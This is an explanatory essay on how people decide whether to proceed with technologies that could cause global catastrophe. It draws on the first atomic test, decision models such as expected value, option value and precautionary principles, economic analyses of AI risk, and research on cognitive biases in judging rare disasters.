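# Bias and caution in decisions about technologies that could cause a global catastrophe: lessons from nuclear energy and synthetic biology for AI

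## What makes the choice about a promising but dangerous technology hard?

A few technologies, such as nuclear energy, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI), offer large benefits but could also cause harm on a scale that earlier inventions could not. The people who develop, fund or regulate them must often decide whether to go ahead before anyone knows how the technology will turn out.

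The danger here is a global catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that would seriously damage human well-being across the world, up to human extinction. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defines existential risk more narrowly, as the risk of humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest able to recover would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

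In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Seth Baum (2014), a risk researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considers technologies that would greatly improve the human condition if they worked but could end civilisation if they failed. He compares the decision to use one to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and ill, with few years left, might accept. Society's decision likewise depends on how bad life would be without the technology as well as on the odds of disaster. Baum leaves open whether any chance of civilisation perishing is small enough to accept. He thinks some technologies, such as nuclear fusion power and space colonisation, avoid the dilemma because they promise major benefits without a comparable downside.

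Nuclear power supplies electricity without burning coal or gas, but an accident can contaminate the land around a plant. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) describes how synthetic biology, the design of organisms for human purposes, could turn algae into fuel and toxic waste into harmless sludge. Synthetic biology could also produce a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory or that someone releases on purpose. AI could give people machines that work things out for themselves, but Bess fears that people will lose control of them or turn them into weapons.

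Nuclear power matters here because engineers, regulators and the public have made and disputed decisions about its risks since the 1950s, which gives it a far longer record than synthetic biology or AI. Reactor accidents are not global catastrophes, however. Bess sorts technological harm into five levels, and no reactor accident has exceeded the mildest, which is the destruction of a city and its surroundings. Nuclear war could do far more harm, because smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and cause famine for billions, as Baum notes.

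### The first atomic test

The earliest well-documented case of the dilemma is the test of the first atomic bomb, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, Robert Oppenheimer, later the bomb project's scientific director, had led a meeting of a small group of physicists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would heat the air to temperatures never before reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

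Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later recalled thinking it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. His colleague Hans Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely", as he put it in an interview that Bess quotes. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer went ahead because German scientists might be building a bomb too, and they planned to estimate the risk as the work continued.

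The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a parcel of hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a classified report, which *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains step by step. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men estimated it from the size of the nucleus. They did the calculation once with that estimate held constant and once with it reduced at low energies, where the electric repulsion between nuclei makes fusion rarer. Each reaction could yield up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles). Some of the energy passes to electrons, which emit X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The calculated loss exceeded the gain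 at every temperature.

The three men called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and it has to stay above 1. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage in which they found it "disquieting" that the ratio fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At that point, the margin would have disappeared if fusion had been 60% more productive than they assumed. But 10 MeV corresponds to more than a hundred billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to a few million. The bomb would also have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, according to the abstract as printed in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

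Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nonetheless ended by writing that their argument was complex and that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work "highly desirable". Baum cites these lines as a sign that the risk gave the physicists pause before they took it, but the report dates from 1946, the year after the test. In July 1945 the physicists had Bethe's estimate and the other wartime calculations, but no measured fusion rates, and without those, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody could call ignition impossible. Experimenters measured the rates in the 1950s with an accelerator at Oak Ridge, though for reasons of secrecy nobody told them directly why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

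People at the test site differed in how confident they were that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The evening before, Enrico Fermi had offered his colleagues bets on whether it would. Bethe said afterwards that the thought never occurred to him that morning. James Conant, who helped oversee the project, believed for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

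A handful of scientists in a secret military project thus accepted a risk on behalf of everyone alive. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them for checking at all, but objects that secrecy ruled out external review and that people who wanted the weapon for their country had a motive to find it safe. He also doubts that such calculations deserve the trust they gained by turning out right. In 1954 the physicists at Los Alamos, who by then knew much more about fusion, predicted a yield of 5 megatons for a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert, but it reacted, and the yield was three times what they had predicted.

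Ord's point can be put as a sum. The chance of ignition equals

P(argument sound) × P(ignition if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(ignition if flawed).

When a calculation gives a tiny probability of catastrophe, most of the remaining danger may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. An error the size of Castle Bravo's would not have closed the gap between a few million degrees and a hundred billion. But that error occurred because the physicists had left out a reaction, and a safety margin for one reaction gives little protection against another that nobody has considered.

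The reason for taking the risk had also changed. Compton had weighed it against the threat of a Nazi bomb, which had first justified the work. By April 1945 that threat "had all but vanished" (The Nation, 2025), and by July the hope was to make Japan surrender without an invasion, which was still a large benefit.

### Two ways to be wrong

People can err by proceeding with a technology when they should refrain, or by refraining when they should proceed. Whether they chose well depends on what they could know at the time, since a reckless decision can turn out well and a sound one can turn out badly. The first nuclear test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that does not show whether the few physicists who considered the risk had checked enough to justify the test.

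Needless caution deprives people of technology's benefits. Over the past 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80 years, and Beckstead and Ord attribute a large part of both gains to technology. These figures already reflect the harm from accidents and side effects. They are strong evidence against habitually refusing new technology, but weak evidence about a technology whose worst outcome would be global, because they don't yet include an outcome of that kind.

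Choosing not to use a technology can also do harm. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They argue that once the means exist, doing nothing is also a decision with long-term consequences. The consequence here would be continued warming, which in some scenarios would bring combinations of heat and humidity that people could not survive without air conditioning.

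The harm from developing a dangerous technology is also easier to see than the harm from rejecting a beneficial one. Survivors would notice a catastrophe, but nobody can identify the people whom an undeveloped medicine would have saved. Those who reject a project because it seems risky rarely learn whether it would have been dangerous.

### Why experience teaches so little

People improve at most skills because they find out about their mistakes soon and often. A weather forecaster, for example, learns the next day whether it rained. Decisions about global risks offer almost no such practice, and a safe outcome is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose one physicist in 1945 had put the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere at 1 in 10, and another had put it at 1 in a billion. The first would have given a safe test a 90% chance, and the second would have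 been nearly certain of it. A safe test should therefore shift an observer's odds towards the second physicist's estimate by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Even a hundred independent trials without a disaster are compatible with a risk of nearly 3% per trial, since at that risk all hundred would still be safe about 5% of the time.

Humans have existed for some 2,000 centuries, and Beckstead and Ord use this long record to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. If that risk had been 1 in 500 per century, the probability of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, which is below 2%. Nobody can make the same argument for a technology that is a few decades old, because its record is too short.

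People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from the past. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents and managers treated the largest flood in recent memory as the largest they needed to worry about. He also cites the essayist Nassim Taleb's observation that the cost of a precaution is easy to calculate, but its benefit is a disaster that did not happen and might not have happened anyway. It can therefore be impossible to tell whether an official averted a catastrophe or wasted money on a threat that was never real.

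Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are plain, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere is an extreme case. Full-scale use would teach people the most about the method but would also make it dangerous to abandon. The particles fall out within about five or ten years and must be replaced, so if a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would otherwise have reached.

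Where evidence is this thin, experts may face deep uncertainty, which means they cannot agree on the probabilities, the model for estimating them, or the value of the outcomes. Baum offers the example of radio messages to other civilisations. In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent one to a star cluster 25,000 light years away. Some people expect contact to bring knowledge, while others expect enslavement or death, and no reply could arrive for nearly 50,000 years. The physicists of 1942 were better placed because they shared a theory of what would make the air burn and knew which measurement was missing.

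### Biased judgement and distorted incentives

Poor feedback lets errors persist, but it does not explain why they would tend in one direction. A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that pushes estimates or choices in a predictable direction. A distorted incentive makes a choice good for the decision-maker but bad for society, even when nobody misjudges the facts. A company that would keep the profits of a launch but bear only a small share of the losses from a disaster can estimate the odds perfectly and still take too much risk. A regulator who gets blame for every accident but no credit for useful approvals has an incentive to be too cautious.

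Rivalry between states or firms is the incentive that most worries Bess. He argues that efforts to restrain dangerous technologies have failed because each party reasons that "someone else will beat us to it". Each may be right about the others, in which case better judgement alone would not stop the race. Training can at best correct a misjudgement, so a bad incentive calls for different rules or different people in charge. In practice, misjudgement and bad incentives mix. Ord, for example, suspects that patriotic physicists were prone to motivated thinking. But a motive to underestimate a danger does not prove that anyone did so, and later measurements supported the physicists' conclusion.

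The literature on bias in judgements of global risk goes back largely to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He took findings from the "heuristics and biases" programme in psychology, which studies mental shortcuts and the errors they cause, and asked what they implied for threats to humanity as a whole. The experiments dealt with smaller things, such as guesses about causes of death, bets on dice and the price of travel insurance. The same errors plausibly distort judgements about extinction, but the experiments did not test this.

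In 2025 two cognitive scientists at Carleton University, Davies and Roy-Stang, extended the exercise to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They reviewed a longer list of biases and worked out how each might affect developers, policymakers and the public. Biases may lead people to overrate the danger after watching a film about killer robots, or to underrate it after hearing many corporate assurances of safety. Psychologists have named more than 200 biases, often giving the same one several names, and Davies and Roy-Stang chose theirs by perceived relevance to AI. Much of their analysis is therefore prediction, and they propose experiments to test it. They also suggest that researchers in biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change work with cognitive scientists on the same questions, especially to find practical remedies.

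## What rule should decide whether to proceed, wait or stop?

Calling a decision biased requires some idea of what the right decision would have been. Economists and decision theorists usually use expected value as the standard, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

### A worked example

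Take an invented technology that brings society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it causes a disaster. The chance of disaster is p. Proceeding now is worth

100(1 − p) − 10,000p,

and stopping for good is worth 0. Society could also wait and test the technology. Waiting costs a fifth of the benefit, because people go without the technology in the meantime. The test catches three dangers in four and raises no false alarms. When it finds a danger, society stops and loses nothing, so disaster strikes only in the quarter of dangerous cases that the test misses. That makes waiting worth

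80(1 − p) − 2,500p.

Proceeding is best when p is below about 0.27%, waiting is best from there up to about 3.1%, and stopping is best above that.

| Chance of disaster | Proceed now | Wait and test | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 77 | 0 | Proceed |
| 0.25% | 75 | 74 | 0 | Proceed |
| 1% | −1 | 54 | 0 | Wait |
| 2% | −102 | 28 | 0 | Wait |
| 4% | −304 | −23 | 0 | Stop |

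Without the option to wait, society would proceed at any risk below about 1% and stop at any risk above it. At 1%, proceeding and stopping are both worth almost nothing, while waiting is worth 54. The difference is the option value of waiting, the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until people know more.

A delay in which nobody learns anything has no option value. It loses a fifth of the benefit and leaves the danger unchanged. In this example, unless the test catches more than one danger in five, waiting is never the best choice, whatever p is. Even a good test isn't worth waiting for if p is too high. If p is 2% before the test, a pass lowers it to about 0.5%, and society should go ahead. If p is 4%, a pass lowers it only to about 1%, which is still too high for a benefit that has shrunk to 80. Since no test result would then justify going ahead, society may as well stop at once.

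If the true p is 2% but the decision-makers judge it to be 0.25%, they proceed, and their choice is worth −102, when waiting would have been worth 28. If the true p is 0.1% and they judge it to be 4%, they stop, and society forgoes about 90. Some misjudgements do no damage. For example, decision-makers who mistake 2% for 1% still wait, as they should.

Needless caution loses at most the benefit of 100, whereas the expected loss from recklessness grows with the true risk. Proceeding when p is really 10% has an expected value of −910. A low estimate of p therefore needs particularly careful checking, including for the chance that the calculation behind it is wrong. But the estimate should not be inflated, because the formula already counts the loss in full.

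### How much risk is growth worth?

The figures of 100 and 10,000 were arbitrary. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones derives the equivalent figures for AI from the value that people place on their own lives. Economists infer this value from evidence such as the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Jones puts it at about $250,000 for a year of life in the United States, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption.

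In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

v(c) < g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10. Since v(c) starts at 6, using AI is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer they have more to lose and gain less from further growth, so v(c) rises, and when it reaches 10 they should stop. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5 and they should never start. Jones describes both risks as "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the answer can change.

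How long people should accept the 1% yearly risk of extinction depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer, which economists express as a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. People should then continue for 40 years, by which time consumption would have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

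Jones's fuller model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that people take when they first deploy the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| What AI delivers if humanity survives | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
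| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because it cannot raise well-being above the ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they would lose to extinction. A threshold of 4.9% means treating extinction as about 19 times as bad as the growth is good. More caution was warranted in the invented example because the loss was 100 times the benefit.

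Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 3 and AI would make unlimited consumption possible, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%, because there is more future to lose. If AI would also halve the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk to about 90%, because future people would live longer too.

These thresholds depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Each individual faces the same risk of death in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this view could lower the thresholds. Because v(c) rises with consumption, his model also implies that the poor should accept more risk than the rich, much as Baum's broke and ill gambler had more reason to play Russian roulette. But a global risk falls on rich and poor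 alike, and a better estimate of p would not settle whose preferences should count.

Jones's model also has no option to wait, although he notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can. Tom Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

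### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The invented example assumed that waiting would produce a good test. In practice, that depends on how people find out about a technology's dangers.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none is coming. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from switching. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes soon, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back and by the harm from being stuck with the new technology.

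The sectors where misuse would do the least harm should therefore adopt first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. In one illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if so, it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that adopt could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

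It seems odd that a better technology should spread more slowly, but one reason is that it does more damage when people misuse it, so the potential loss grows along with the benefit. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. But the result holds only after an initial period, and only if the damage in a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. When Acemoglu and Lensman drop the second condition, faster growth can favour faster adoption.

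Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the invented example, a developer who kept the whole benefit but bore only a hundredth of the loss would do best to proceed at once if the risk were below about 21%, whereas society should stop at 3.1%. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms may use the technology freely where it could do little harm but must wait until a set date to use it elsewhere.

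People in this model learn equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Joshua Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology.

Suppose that a technology can be used for two periods, and that in each it is worth 1 if it is harmless and −2 if it is harmful. If people can't learn which it is, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below a third. If a period of full use shows whether it is harmful and people can then withdraw it, adopting it is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one half. At 45%, for example, they lose 0.35 on average in the first period but gain 0.55 on average in the second, because they continue only if the technology has proved harmless.

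If people cannot withdraw the technology, those who would otherwise have adopted it fully should hold back, and those who would have refused it may do better to start on a small scale. When learning comes from lab research, it is never a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

Gans mostly considers harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which people can observe and survive. His argument for early use is weaker for a global catastrophe, where the first clear sign of danger might be the disaster itself. It still partly holds if smaller accidents would give warning. Physicists learned from the Castle Bravo test that they had left a reaction out of their calculations, but they could learn this only because the world survived the mistake. A small trial helps when its failures resemble those that could cause a catastrophe and people can still withdraw the technology afterwards.

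A second paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), argues that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Developers who expect to be liable take possible harm into account when they choose what to develop. But in the main version of the paper's model, harm is at most twice the gain from one successful innovation. Liability does little to deter a developer who could never pay for the damage, and it has no deterrent effect if no court would survive to order payment.

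### Precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that a serious danger exists. In *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) compare several versions to judge whether people should make inheritable changes to the genes of human embryos.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This rules out one bad argument for delay but leaves the choice of measures open. Critics call it empty because hardly anyone would demand full certainty. Koplin and colleagues reply that interest groups have exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They cite lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke among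 the dangers that governments were late to act on.

The 1998 Wingspread Statement goes further and calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect. It also calls for decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including taking no action. "Seas at Risk", a 1994 conference declaration, is stronger still. It says that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity. Under that rule, society would have to give up the technology in the example even at a risk of one in a million, where proceeding is worth almost the full 100.

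The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. Unchecked climate change will probably kill many people, so the principle requires cuts in emissions. Those cuts may also harm many people by disrupting economies, so the principle forbids them too. Limiting the principle to catastrophes doesn't remove the contradiction, because someone can argue that drastic cuts would destabilise governments and make nuclear war more likely.

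Expected value can still guide the decision when both going ahead and stopping are dangerous. Suppose that stopping the technology in this example also carried a 1% chance of losing 10,000, perhaps because the technology would have prevented a pandemic. Stopping would then be worth −100 instead of 0, and waiting would be better than stopping until p reached nearly 7%, instead of 3.1%. Under the strong principle, society could neither go ahead nor stop.

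Sunstein charges that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Some defenders respond by requiring only those precautions whose benefits outweigh their costs. That removes the contradiction, but as Koplin and colleagues point out, one might then drop the principle and call for cost-benefit analysis instead. The principle adds something only if there is a reason to give certain harms more weight than they get in an expected-value calculation.

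One possible reason is that people tend to underrate those harms. The legal scholar David Dana argues that people give too much weight to losses that are certain, such as higher energy bills, and too little to uncertain or distant ones, such as a climate catastrophe. A precautionary rule could counteract this bias. In the invented example, people judged a 2% risk to be 0.25%, which was too low by a factor of eight. If they always made this error, they could multiply every estimate by eight and choose correctly.

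The correction does harm, however, when people haven't made the error. People who rightly judged p to be 0.5% would raise it to 4%, stop, and give up an option worth 67. Biases can also point in opposite directions. Koplin and colleagues note that unfamiliar risks may frighten people too much, while short-sightedness may lead them to neglect harm to later generations. They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether a correction for bias would count for or against editing embryos. The bias argument for precaution therefore needs evidence that people underrate the particular danger, and of roughly how much they underrate it.

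John Weckert and James Moor offer a different, moral reason to give harm extra weight. They hold that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Giving the disaster double weight in the invented example would lower the limit for proceeding from 0.27% to 0.13%, and the limit for waiting from 3.1% to 1.6%. The rule would be more cautious but would not forbid everything. However, there is no general agreement on the moral distinction or on how much extra weight to give harm.

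Koplin and colleagues propose a rule that gives priority to keeping people above a decent standard of well-being. They imagine a scale from 0 (death) to 100, with 80 as the decent minimum. Under their rule, someone at 95 should refuse a treatment with a 99% chance of raising her to 100 and a 1% chance of killing her, even though it would increase her expected well-being from 95 to 99. Someone at 50 should accept it. Jones reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people who already live well also have less reason to gamble.

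### Choosing without a probability

Calculating expected value requires an estimate of p, and under deep uncertainty experts may not agree on one. The maximin rule, which requires no such estimate, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the invented technology, the worst outcome of proceeding is a loss of 10,000, and so is the worst outcome of waiting, because the test can miss a danger. Under maximin, society should therefore stop, however small p is.

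The philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin only when there is a plausible threat of serious harm, decision-makers lack reliable information about the probabilities, and they care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Koplin and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with the example of a patient whose health is at 10 on a scale of 100. She is offered a treatment with a 99% chance of gaining 90 points and a 1% chance of losing one. Under maximin, she should refuse it. Decisions about powerful technologies often fail to meet the last condition, because people who might be cured of a disease have good reason to care about the gains.

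Robust decision-making, which analysts at the RAND Corporation did much to develop, is less extreme. Analysts calculate how each option would perform under many assumptions and look for one that does tolerably well across the whole range. They often measure performance by regret, the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded.

Suppose that experts' estimates of p for the invented technology run from 0.1% to 4%. Proceeding could then fall short of the best choice by as much as 304, stopping by 90 and waiting by only 23, even though waiting is not the best choice at either end of the range. If someone makes a case for a p of 10%, however, waiting could fall short by as much as 178, and stopping becomes the safer choice. This change happens once the top of the range passes about 6.6%. People using this method therefore don't have to agree on a single value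 of p, but they still have to agree on which values to take seriously.

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise existential risk researchers for relying on expected value when probabilities are tiny and very uncertain, which is where it works worst. They argue that putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific, and that the calculation can hide a contested judgement about what is valuable. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that if there is even a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives.

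Numbers that large overwhelm everything else in the calculation. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In the invented example, doubling the loss roughly halves the limits on p, so a large enough loss would rule out any technology with even the slightest risk.

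The same reasoning can support going ahead. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Either proceeding or stopping could then lead to astronomical losses, and the choice depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. This problem closely resembles Sunstein's objection to strong precaution.

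Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers set aside dangers that fail a test of plausibility, and that a wider public help decide which risks are worth taking. A plausibility test still requires a rough judgement of probability, and a danger just below the threshold would be ignored completely. Their criticism also applies less to modest uses of expected value. To act in the invented example, people need only judge whether p is below 0.27%, above 3.1% or in between, though experts on a new technology may disagree even about that.

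### What would citizens pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid astronomical numbers by valuing only lives that governments already value. They examine measures the United States could fund for a decade to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the measures would cost less than $400 billion and assume they would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

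The world's population is below nine billion, so a catastrophe of that size would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save 181,500 American lives on average. American agencies infer the money value of a life saved in this way from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

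Several of these assumptions understate the programme's benefits, since they ignore lives saved abroad and the value of preventing smaller disasters. But the result depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, and there is no measurement behind that figure. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but by their figures the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a sceptic who expects only half of the assumed 0.1 points could reject it.

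Some philosophers would go further and treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on that view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They think cost-benefit analysis, already a standard tool of government, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on that view. This partly answers Cremer and Kemp, because the analysis bases the value of a life on citizens' own choices. But the probabilities remain uncertain, and it is unclear whether what people pay to avoid small personal risks is a good guide to what they would pay to prevent the deaths of most of humanity.

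Most of the measures are protections, such as prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and research on AI safety. A government could pay for them without first deciding whether a dangerous technology should go ahead. For the hypothetical technology, a test that caught 90% of dangers instead of 75% would raise the value of waiting at a 2% risk from 28 to 58.

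## How do people misjudge rare disasters?

To decide whether to go ahead with a technology, wait or stop, people need to estimate how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do and how large the benefits would be. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found predictable errors in all three estimates. Some errors lead people to overestimate the risk of a rare disaster, others lead them to underestimate it, and many can do either, depending on the circumstances.

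### Judging frequency by memory

More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to call to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this in 1973 as an example of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily one can think of examples. The habit often gives a good answer, because common things tend to be easier to remember.

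People are bad at judging how common different causes of death are. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many deaths various causes produced. People greatly overestimated the rare causes and greatly underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and they wrongly ranked homicide above both diabetes and stomach cancer. A year later, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors closely followed the papers' coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations don't show whether the papers shaped readers' beliefs or catered to fears readers already had.

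The rare causes of death that people overestimated had all happened, and some had made the news. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky suspects that people underestimate the risk of one. The closest evidence comes from flood plains, where dams and levees make floods rarer. People living behind them seem to feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the floods that still get through do enough damage to raise the average yearly loss.

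When a kind of disaster has never happened, people can draw on examples from fiction instead. Yudkowsky noticed that many news stories about AI cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He suggested that readers recall such films much as they would recall a real case, which would raise their estimates of the risk. However, films have not made AI one of the first threats most people think of. When pollsters asked British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

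### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Davies and Roy-Stang use the term "normalcy bias" for the tendency to expect events to unfold as they usually do, even when there are signs of a threat. They cite evidence from disasters, in which people often take time to believe a warning or obey an evacuation order. This bias leads to too little caution, and it is hard to unlearn because people who expect an ordinary day are nearly always right.

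A gamble that loses money on average can still have a good record for a long time. Suppose each round pays $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. A player loses $10.20 per round on average. Yet the chance of winning ten rounds in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and after 34 rounds about half of all players will not have lost once. To those players, the bet looks like a steady source of income. Taleb calls the rare, enormous loss a Black Swan.

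Davies and Roy-Stang think a run of useful AI products could reassure investors and governments in the same way. But in a laboratory experiment they cite, participants updated their beliefs about Black Swan losses much as probability theory prescribes, once the experimenters had removed confusing information and incentives.

### Stories with too many details

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to students as an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked several statements about her by probability. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, 85% of them thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two things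 together to be more probable than one of them alone. A replication found the error in 58.1% of participants.

Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that reading in another experiment, which used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green at the front. The longer sequence cannot turn up unless the shorter one does, yet 65% of the 125 students bet on the longer one. It has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

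Professionals make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group gave significantly higher estimates for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. Business students due to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but another group offered only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip.

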